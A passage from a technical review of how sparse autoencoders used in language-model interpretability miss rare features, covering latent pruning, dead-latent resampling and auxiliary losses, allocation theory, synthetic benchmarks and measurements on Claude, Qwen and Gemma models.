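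Martin-Linares and Ling score each latent by taking a high quantile of the product over all sampled tokens, for example the 99th percentile. They chose this over the maximum because it favors latents that matter repeatedly and is less sensitive to single outliers. It also excludes latents that fire rarely. If a latent fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens, its 99th percentile is zero, and a latent with a score of zero never enters the core, however large its effect when it fires. The forgery latent, which fires on 1 token in 100,000, would score above zero only with a quantile above 0.99999, which is nearly the maximum they wanted to avoid.

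This is the strictest frequency rule among the methods considered here, but it does less harm to rare features than the arithmetic suggests. Only 197 of the roughly 65,000 latents in the final dictionaries come from the core, and the rest can learn rare features in the ordinary way. But a rare latent has no guaranteed place in the next dictionary, so someone who has worked out what it means might have to find it again after retraining.

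Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with image models and deleted the latents they scored as less useful. They gave each of 65,536 latents an interpretability score, for how well its activations matched a concept from a fixed list, and a steerability score. To measure steerability, they showed the model a blank white image, forced the latent to a high value, and checked whether the model's one-word description of the image matched the concept. They ranked the latents by the sum of the two scores and kept the top 30,000.

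The steerability score measures what a latent does when the researchers activate it, so it does not depend on how often the latent fires on its own. A latent for something seen once in a million images can score as well as any other. The interpretability score is less suited to unexpected features, because it relies on a list of 1,197 visual concepts and a latent for anything else is scored by its resemblance to a listed concept. Both scores were below average for 36% of the latents, a group that Kulkarni and colleagues describe as "largely inactive". This group had 23,763 latents, but the researchers removed 35,536, so at least 11,773 of the discarded latents were above average on one or both scores.

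They then trained extra units for concepts that a user names and the remaining dictionary lacks. Many concepts were missing before any pruning: 27% and 45% of those on two lists related to ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the SAE, had no latent. This count gives each latent only its best label, so it may overstate the gap. But it suggests that deleting latents was not the main reason concepts were missing, at least in this dictionary. Training extra units also helps only with concepts that somebody thinks to name.

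### How long a latent must be silent to count as dead

Most SAE training recipes look for latents that have stopped firing and try to make them fire again, without ranking the latents that are still alive. A rare feature's latent can be mistaken for a dead one when it works but the feature hasn't appeared in the recent training data.

If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it stays silent for T tokens is (1 − p)ᵀ, or very nearly exp(−pT). The windows in use differ enormously. Gao and colleagues typically waited 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues waited about 102 million. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses 100 training steps for GPT-2 and 1,000 for the larger model Mistral. The table assumes batches of 4,096 tokens for the shortest window:

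| Firing rate | Silent for 100 batches (0.4 million tokens) | Silent for 10 million tokens | Silent for 102 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1 million | 66% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |
| 1 in 10 million | 96% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.6% | 90% | 36% |

When a window is counted in steps, its length in tokens depends on the batch size. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, so 100 steps cover 13 million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens would almost never go that long without firing, but with the smaller batches it would look dead two times out of three.

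The formula also underestimates the chance that a rare latent stays silent if the training data is in its original order, because rare subjects come in clumps. An article about forgery may mention it ten times, and the next thousand articles not at all. If a latent fires in bursts of ten, a rate of one in a million means one burst in ten million tokens, and the chance of silence over 10 million tokens rises from 0.005% to 37%. Thorough shuffling removes the problem. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and mixed them together before training.

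Frequent checks also create more chances to mistake a live latent for a dead one. Bricken and colleagues checked four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run. A rule that checks continuously has many more chances for error. Over the 40 billion tokens of the GPT-4 run, a latent firing once per million tokens would have about 40,000 gaps between firings, and about two of them should exceed 10 million tokens. Whether that is a problem depends on what happens to a latent wrongly declared dead.

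### Resetting and reviving dead latents

Resampling erases everything the latent has learned. To choose its new direction, Bricken and colleagues computed the loss on 819,200 random inputs, drew one input for each dead latent with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss, and pointed the latent's decoder at that input. They set the encoder to the same direction at a fifth of the average strength, so the latent would fire only weakly at first, and reset the optimizer's memory for those weights. This worked better than doing nothing or restarting the latents from random weights, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

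This could help rare features, because the dictionary reconstructs an input badly when no latent covers a feature it contains. In the forged-contract example, the squared error is 0.81 without a forgery latent and 0.05 with it. If ordinary inputs have an error of 0.05 and the loss is just the squared error, squaring the loss makes a forgery token 262 times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary one. With forgery on 1 token in 100,000, the sample would contain about eight forgery tokens, and each dead latent would have a 0.26% chance of being assigned one. A thousand dead latents would produce two or three candidates for a forgery latent. If forgery were ten times rarer, the sample would have a 44% chance of containing no forgery tokens.

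Even when the draw picks a forgery token, the new latent points at the whole activation, which in the example is mostly contract law. Its cosine similarity with the forgery direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is only 0.46. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) uses a variant that points the latent at the residual, the part of the input that the dictionary failed to rebuild. In the example, the residual has a similarity of 0.98 with the forgery direction, so the latent would start in nearly the right direction. But the variant draws inputs uniformly, so the chance of picking a forgery token falls back to 1 in 100,000 for each dead latent. Drawing inputs by loss and pointing the latent at the residual would seem to combine the two advantages.

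The more common remedy today is an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents without resetting their weights. In the version that Gao and colleagues call AuxK, the main dictionary first reconstructs the activation, leaving an error. The 512 dead latents with the highest values on that token then reconstruct that error, and the squared error of this second reconstruction enters the training loss with a weight of 1/32. This adds about 10% to the compute. A rare latent wrongly declared dead loses nothing and gets some extra training on the errors until it next fires.

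Like resampling, AuxK should help the autoencoder learn rare features, because the common features have mostly been subtracted from e. A dead latent also doesn't have to compete with the contract-law latent for one of the k places. But the auxiliary loss is still averaged over tokens, so it doesn't weight rare features equally with common ones. In the example, forgery adds 0.0000076 to the average squared error, and any leftover error in a common feature affects the dead latents more than that.

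It certainly revives latents. Without any remedy, Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents. With AuxK, and with each encoder direction initially parallel to its decoder direction, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent dictionary. More recent figures look similar:

- On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 61%, 83% and 78% of latents were dead at three different layers without the auxiliary loss. With it the share was about 0%.
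- For an autoencoder trained on text embeddings for medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a drop from 29.4% to 0.4% with k at 64, and from 14.1% to 2.0% with k at 128.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the idea to transcoders, which are trained to predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. But small choices in the code can disable it. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that many inactive latents have negative encoder outputs. If the auxiliary step passes these outputs through a ReLU, they become zero and the latents get no gradient. The paper fixes this with a leaky ReLU, which lets a small negative signal through.

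### The case for filtering by frequency

In early SAEs, most of the rarest latents were junk, which is a real argument for discarding them. In very wide dictionaries, most latents belonged to the near-silent cluster that Bricken and colleagues could not interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers a preliminary explanation, which is that these latents never learned a useful direction. Whenever one fired, it increased the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training pushed its encoder weights and bias down until it hardly fired.

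The same account explains why so many of the failing latents had nearly identical encoders. Some neurons in the language model were weakly active on almost all text, so encoder weights on those neurons could act as an extra negative bias. All the failing latents ended up with such weights. On this explanation, they were gradually dying, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that more of them died with longer training.

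If that is right, these latents fired rarely because they had failed, and their low firing rate isn't evidence of how common any concept is. Some of them could still be latents that started to learn a rare concept and failed, and deleting those afterwards would lose nothing more. A latent that is starting to learn forgery will at first misfire on other text. In the running example, a misfire with a value of 0.1 adds about 0.011 to the loss on that token, and a correct firing saves 0.75. With one forgery token in 100,000, about 70 misfires in the same stretch of text would cancel the benefit. A latent for a common concept can misfire far more often while it learns and still reduce the loss.

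In practice, it is hard to separate junk latents from rare ones that work. Firing rate often separated them perfectly in small experiments, but the two groups overlapped in runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty. Any cutoff within the overlap would have removed good latents or kept bad ones. Bricken and colleagues could still tell them apart by also using each latent's bias and how closely its encoder and decoder directions agreed. A filter that used all three measurements would be safer for rare concepts than one based on firing rate alone, and it would need no extra data.

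There may also be less junk to filter than there was. Gao and colleagues did not see a separate low-frequency cluster in their TopK dictionaries. The logarithm of the firing rate roughly followed a bell curve, whose peak moved toward rarer latents as the dictionary grew. They note that one firing in ten million tokens is in some sense the minimum rate, because below it a latent counts as dead and the auxiliary loss starts to act on it. But they counted firings over 15 million tokens, so a latent at that rate would have fired once or twice, and the estimates are imprecise in the range where the old cluster used to be.

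*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data in which the true features are known, reports that BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka autoencoders still have many dead or nearly dead latents at low L0, even with an auxiliary loss. Most of these latents fire occasionally. The paper interprets them as a sign that training has settled into a poor solution. Anthropic made much the same diagnosis in 2024.

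A dictionary with no dead latents can still be worse than one with some. On the same benchmark, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents and scored how well they matched the true directions, where 1 is a perfect match. With 768-dimensional data, autoencoders with an L1 penalty had no dead latents and scored 0.60, while BatchTopK autoencoders had between 39 and 49 dead latents and scored about 0.72.

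## Theory and synthetic data: which features an average loss recovers

An SAE trained with no masking, pruning or resetting can still leave out rare features. It has a fixed number of latents, and the average loss is lowest when those latents cover the features that reduce error the most over the whole dataset. A simple model shows which features those are, and experiments on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, test whether training finds them.

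### Allocating a fixed number of latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a budgeting problem. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in the space this feature occupies, and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. The loss on a token is then a sum of separate losses, one for each feature present. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and gets nᵢ latents, the average loss is

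loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

Here N is the size of the dictionary, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest loss that nᵢ latents can achieve on feature i when it occurs.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that has strength 1 whenever it is present. A feature without a latent then adds a squared error of 1. One latent removes that error and leaves only the sparsity penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the feature's frequency. Since 1 − λ is the same for every feature, N latents lower the loss most when the N most frequent features get one each and the rarer features get none.

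This is a bias in the sense defined earlier, and it needs no importance score, only a shortage of latents.

A larger dictionary lowers the frequency cutoff. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank i as a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α), so the loss from features missing from a dictionary of size N falls as N^−α. With α at 0.5, a dictionary 100 times larger reaches features 1,000 times rarer, but the remaining loss falls only to a tenth.

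### How strong a rare feature has to be

Features in a real model differ in strength as well as frequency. When the sparsity penalty is small, a latent for a feature with frequency pᵢ and strength sᵢ reduces the average loss by about pᵢsᵢ², so the best dictionary contains latents for the features with the largest pᵢsᵢ².

A rare feature can therefore get a latent if it is strong enough. Suppose α is 0.5, every other feature has strength 1, and the dictionary has a million latents. The feature ranked ten millionth by frequency then gets a latent if its strength is above 5.6.

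The L1 penalty also excludes any feature weaker than λ/2, however often it occurs.

### Features that take more than one latent

Some features have several dimensions, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle in Llama-3.1-8B. A second latent is useless for a feature with a single direction, but with more latents on a circle, each can cover a shorter arc and reconstruct it more accurately. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. Those latents might have been more useful to an interpretability researcher if they had covered rarer features.

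To see when this becomes a serious problem, suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^−β. One more latent for feature i then saves about

pᵢ · β · nᵢ^−(1+β)

In the best allocation, this saving is equal for all features that have latents, because otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. So nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). Under the power law for frequencies, this makes nᵢ proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β).

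If β is larger than α, γ is below 1, and the number of features with latents grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, γ is above 1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary gets. The number of features with latents then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, ten times as many latents cover 5.4 times as many features.

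A single feature with a slowly falling loss curve could take up most of a dictionary. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary of 100 million latents in which only the most frequent feature had such a curve. The best allocation covered just 3 million features and assigned the other 97 million latents to that one.

They doubt that this happens in practice. They measured a β of only about 0.05 for artificial features shaped like hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, but every point on a hollow sphere has the same strength, whereas real features vary in strength. When they let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Tiling a shape would also produce tightly packed decoder directions, and they found few of these in Gemma Scope, Google's published SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

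Their estimates of α are less convincing. One comes from how quickly firing rates fall with rank in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, where the slopes on a logarithmic plot are −0.57 and −0.74. From these they infer an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. In their own formula, however, the slope equals −(1+α), which would make α negative. No positive β could then be smaller than α, so the problem would not arise. They also point out that latents and features may not match one to one, in which case the slopes would not give a reliable estimate of α.

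More recent evidence suggests that real SAEs do use extra latents on such features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the number of latents needed to reconstruct features such as years, colours and days was well above the features' dimensions. For years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

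Bhalla and colleagues did not measure whether rare features had fewer latents as a result. The effect would depend on the size of the dictionary. If a thousand features each took 50 latents, they would fill most of a dictionary of 65,000 latents but only 0.15% of one with 34 million.

### A test with 3,200 known features

The allocation model describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each sample by adding up the directions of the active features, about 20 on average. Firing rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 316,000. Feature strengths varied a little but did not depend on frequency.

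They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and the average number active per input. For each true feature, they looked for the latent with the closest decoder direction. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, although Matryoshka found a few more of medium frequency and missed some of the most frequent.

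The distribution of firing rates explains why the variance score gives so little warning:

| Firing rate | Share of features | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 19% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 23% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 1.4% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 35% | 0.15% |

Because a feature's strength did not depend on its frequency, the last column is also roughly each group's share of the variance. An SAE could miss all of the roughly 1,100 features in the bottom row and lose only about 0.15 percentage points of explained variance.

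Something similar happens with real activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality at 5 million tokens. But for a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million closely matched a latent in the 500-million-token version. These percentages measure agreement with another SAE, which may itself be wrong, but they confirm that dictionaries with quite different latents can reconstruct about equally well.

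Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective biases SAEs toward the most frequent features. The allocation model can't fully explain this bias, because a latent was available for every feature. Three of the four designs also missed many features that were not rare. They recovered only 7–9% of features, and if these were exactly the most frequent ones, the rarest of them would have a firing rate of about 1 in 35. For TopK, which recovered 43%, that rate would be about 1 in 1,100.

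### The same test with equal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with every feature firing on 1 sample in 160. TopK now recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. In BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Making the firing rates unequal, while keeping the average number of active features the same, cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%, which is good evidence of a frequency effect for TopK. Unequal rates helped the other designs. They recovered the most common features when rates were unequal and almost none when rates were equal, so their main problem must be something other than rarity.

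One possible explanation is that many different dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that unless the limit on active latents is strict enough, infinitely many solutions reach a low reconstruction loss without recovering the true features. In its synthetic tests, ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently failed to recover the features, while TopK generally recovered them well. Korznikov and colleagues similarly attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on every sample. BatchTopK applies its limit only across a batch, so training can reach a wider range of solutions.

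The features were also packed very tightly. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude. With 20 features active, these overlaps add up to interference of about 0.45 along an absent feature's direction, while a present feature gives a signal of 1. By chance, around 40 of the 3,180 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical present one. An encoder that reads off each latent in a single step will therefore make many mistakes, whatever the firing rates. Full recovery may require much easier conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves it for features so sparse that at most one is usually active at a time, provided there are enough latents and the overlaps between features are not positive.

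Slow learning could explain why TopK did worse on the rarer features. In a run of 10 million samples, the most common feature would appear about 630,000 times and the rarest about 32 times. Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features more slowly, but Adam, the usual optimizer for SAEs, weakens this dependence on frequency by rescaling each weight's updates according to their recent size.

BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, removes the dependence altogether for an isolated feature. It multiplies each update by the inverse of a matrix that records how often latents are expected to be active, alone and together. For an isolated latent, this means dividing the update by the latent's expected firing rate. If a latent is expected to fire on 1 sample in 1,000, its updates are multiplied by 1,000, which compensates for their rarity.

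On synthetic data, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. It also needed much less training data than standard SAEs or versions of itself with ordinary gradient updates. So SAEs miss at least some rare features because of how they are trained, and a better optimizer can reduce these misses without changing the average loss. But larger updates can't help with a feature that never appears in the training sample, and they would magnify the noise in an estimate based on a handful of occurrences.

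### What happens when L0 is wrong

Korznikov and colleagues could set L0 to the true value because they had created the data. With a language model, researchers have to guess it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that a wrong guess can corrupt the dictionary even if there are enough latents and the features are perfectly perpendicular.

A small example based on their proof shows why. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of samples and together with feature 2 on another 40%. Both have strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per sample. If the SAE has one latent for each feature, it misses one of them whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the second latent instead points halfway between the two features, the SAE reconstructs the joint samples perfectly, and the error is zero. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, which has no latent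 for feature 2 alone.

The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the true features had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the true features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this directly when a smaller SAE that they started at the true solution drifted away from it. In the 50-feature test, every latent mixed several features when L0 was too low, but many latents were still correct when L0 was too high, at 18.

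Starting with L0 too low also does lasting damage. An SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still ended with many wrong latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

A low L0 did the most harm to the latents for frequent features, and even the rarest feature in the test fired on 5% of samples, so these results don't show a bias against rare features. But rare features can suffer from the same mixing. If forgery nearly always appears alongside contract law, an SAE with too few active latents may learn a single latent for forged contracts, which could respond weakly or not at all to a forged painting.

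The mixing depends on features occurring together more or less often than they would by chance. It disappeared when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso removed the correlations in a small test. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the features fired independently and L0 was correct, so mixing doesn't explain their result.

However, it may well affect SAEs in use. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents were best at detecting labelled concepts when L0 was around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. There may be no single right L0 for a whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, they saw signs that the value was too high for some latents and too low for others.

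They also tried a dictionary that was too small, with 25 latents for the 50 features. By the allocation argument, it should contain only the 25 most frequent features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features in a synthetic dataset. The 25 latents mostly followed the common features but also contained traces of the rarer ones, even at the best L0. A feature without its own latent may therefore still affect other latents, but someone reading those latents one at a time would probably mistake its effect for noise.

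### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark *SynthSAEBench* is closer to a language model than the 3,200-feature test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features occur together or only when a broader feature is present. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features their latents matched, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Supervised classifiers trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information about these common features that the SAEs failed to extract.

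Synthetic data can be easier or harder for an SAE than a real model's activations. *SynthSAEBench* presents results on synthetic data as a lower bound on the difficulty, because an SAE that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But in their 3,200-feature test, each feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.35, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*. That paper estimates that a billion features would produce about 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the estimate is right, the 3,200-feature test has far more interference than a real model, and its recovery rates may be too pessimistic.

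The ranking of SAE designs is uncertain too. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, where TopK came first and Matryoshka last. In the benchmark's own results, which don't include TopK, Matryoshka matched the true features best. The two papers used different training settings and slightly different metrics. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, since versions with partly frozen random weights did nearly as well on standard tests.

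Some of the most important settings are guesses, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how often they occur or how strongly the rare ones are represented. *SynthSAEBench* makes rare features slightly weaker than common ones, with average strengths falling from 5 to 4. If real models represented rare dangerous concepts ten times as strongly as ordinary ones, those concepts would take priority under the allocation model over features up to 100 times as common. Real features may also be curved or have several dimensions, and neither test includes such features.

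The tests also provide little evidence about the frequencies that matter most for safety. The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* fires on about 1 sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in the standard training run of 200 million samples. A feature that fired once in 10 million samples would appear about 20 times in the same run. For it to appear 1,000 times, the run would need 10 billion samples, or around 15 hours of training on a single GPU at the benchmark's reported speed.

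## Which concepts are missing from sparse autoencoders trained on language models

Nobody has a list of the features inside a real language model, so researchers can't measure how well an SAE recovers them, as they can with synthetic data. They can instead take named concepts, such as chemical elements or bird markings, and look for a latent that matches each one. They can also compare dictionaries from different training runs, or examine the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct.

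### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They chose 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods). To look for a concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman would fail, but one with the words "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

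They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and those it mentioned rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
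|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Twelve million tokens is about 90 full-length novels. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If a concept must also appear a fixed number of times in the training data before a latent forms for it, the data would have to grow 80-fold and the computation more than 6,000-fold.

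The allocation model also predicts that larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts, but α appears to differ here from the value Michaud and colleagues inferred. The number of alive latents grew about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, and the threshold fell by about the same factor. With α at 0.5, the threshold would have fallen 39-fold. The result fits an α near zero, which is Zipf's law, where the nth most common item is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation.

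Nearly 22 million latents in the largest dictionary were dead, so a shortage of latents can't fully explain the missing concepts. An ideal training process would have used the dead latents for the next most frequent concepts. Their disuse suggests that training often failed to find the directions of rarer concepts even when latents were available.

The exact threshold also depends on how one counts occurrences of a concept. A search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. Some latents for countries fire on descriptions of the country as well as its name, so they can be active on many more tokens than a search for the name would find.

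### Whether a missing latent means a missing feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. In their largest sparse autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model probably contains many more features than they had found.

In a July 2024 note, Chris Olah of Anthropic extended the argument by pointing out that the dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary had found. Olah suggested that the vast majority of features could be very rare and might be practically impossible to find, though he added that their rarity makes them matter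 less.

Both arguments assume that a model that knows about a place has a separate feature for it. The model might instead combine more general features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for New York State would together identify New York City. Their search would then count the city as missing, because neither latent's explanation singles it out.

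How often a concept is spread across several latents may depend on the type of SAE. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts from photographs and Yelp reviews, such as chain saws and one-star ratings. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 were easiest to detect by combining several latents. When the comparison included TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent gave the best result for 12 of the 15. Searching for one latent per concept could therefore make many more concepts appear to be missing from one type of SAE than from another.

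Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives better evidence of real omissions. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger Claude dictionaries and nothing similar among the nearest latents in the smallest. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who copied latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding all the latents that had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10%, so it had missed some information. But larger dictionaries also divide up subjects that smaller ones already cover. One San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

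### The model's training data and the autoencoder's

The Claude measurement can't show whether the SAE or the model caused the gaps. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so an element that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Claude may have learned only a weak feature for such an element, or none. The boroughs count somewhat against that explanation because Claude had learned all of them, but it may not represent each borough separately at the one layer they studied.

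Separating the two causes would require changing the SAE's training text while keeping the model the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats missing or very rare concepts in the training activations as a separate source of failure, and warns that one SAE design can look better than another simply because its training data covered more.

He, Wang and colleagues (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. These pages presumably contain few examples of a chatbot refusing a request, but they still found latents that made the models refuse when activated.

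This might mean that a concept can get a latent even if it is rare in the SAE's training text. But the test counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a latent for apologies in general could have passed. The other measures, the variance explained and the model's prediction loss when it ran on reconstructed activations, are averages, so a missing rare concept would barely change them.

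### Rare traits in annotated photographs

Researchers can count exactly how often a concept occurs in labelled images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* used bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, and trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models. The dictionary that failed on "purple underparts" had only 256 latents, too few to give each of the 312 attributes its own.

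Adding latents might not have been enough to capture purple underparts, because the dictionary would still have had very few examples to learn from. On the bird photographs, larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed test images worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

Other mismatches in the paper had nothing to do with rarity. The latents matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds, but most of the birds had the orange on their undersides. In a separate set of everyday photographs, the latent matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. Supervised classifiers trained on the same image data outperformed every SAE by a wide margin, so the SAEs missed information that was available. But the main scores average over common and rare attributes, so they can't show whether rare attributes do worse in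 general, and the purple birds are only one example.

### Safety latents at different settings

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for the SAE settings that produce the most detailed safety latents. They trained TopK dictionaries of 20,480 latents on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and searched them for latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism.

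For the search, they built 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other was as similar as possible without it. They selected latents that fired often on the first kind and much less on the second, and had a language model write explanations for them. For the output of one of the model's middle layers, the results were:

| Latents active per token (k) | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
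|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with by far the lowest error had no safety latents, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to coverage of these topics. Weng and colleagues attribute the decline to rarity. They think that safety topics make up a small part of what the model represents and that latents tend to cover frequent concepts, so fewer latents go to safety topics as k grows and the latents become less sparse.

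A simpler explanation than rarity is that the latents fire too often. With k at 2,000, the average latent is active on about 10% of tokens. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in a 20-token query 87% of the time, whether or not the sensitive concept was there. With k at 200, the figure would be 18%. A latent that fires on nearly every query can't distinguish the two halves of a pair, whatever it represents, so the same would probably happen with latents for cooking or football.

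The four topics weren't rare in this experiment either, since Weng and colleagues trained the SAEs on questions and answers about them. The results are useful for choosing k, but they don't show what happens to a safety concept that the training text hardly mentions.

### Importance rankings that change between runs

A latent's contribution to reconstruction can be misleading even when the latent fires often. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries on the same activations from different random starting points. They ranked the latents in each dictionary by ablation damage, the rise in the language model's prediction loss when one latent is set to zero. They then checked whether each latent had a match in another run, defined as a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

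In GPT-2, the most important latents reappeared less reliably than random ones. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Four other models had similar results.

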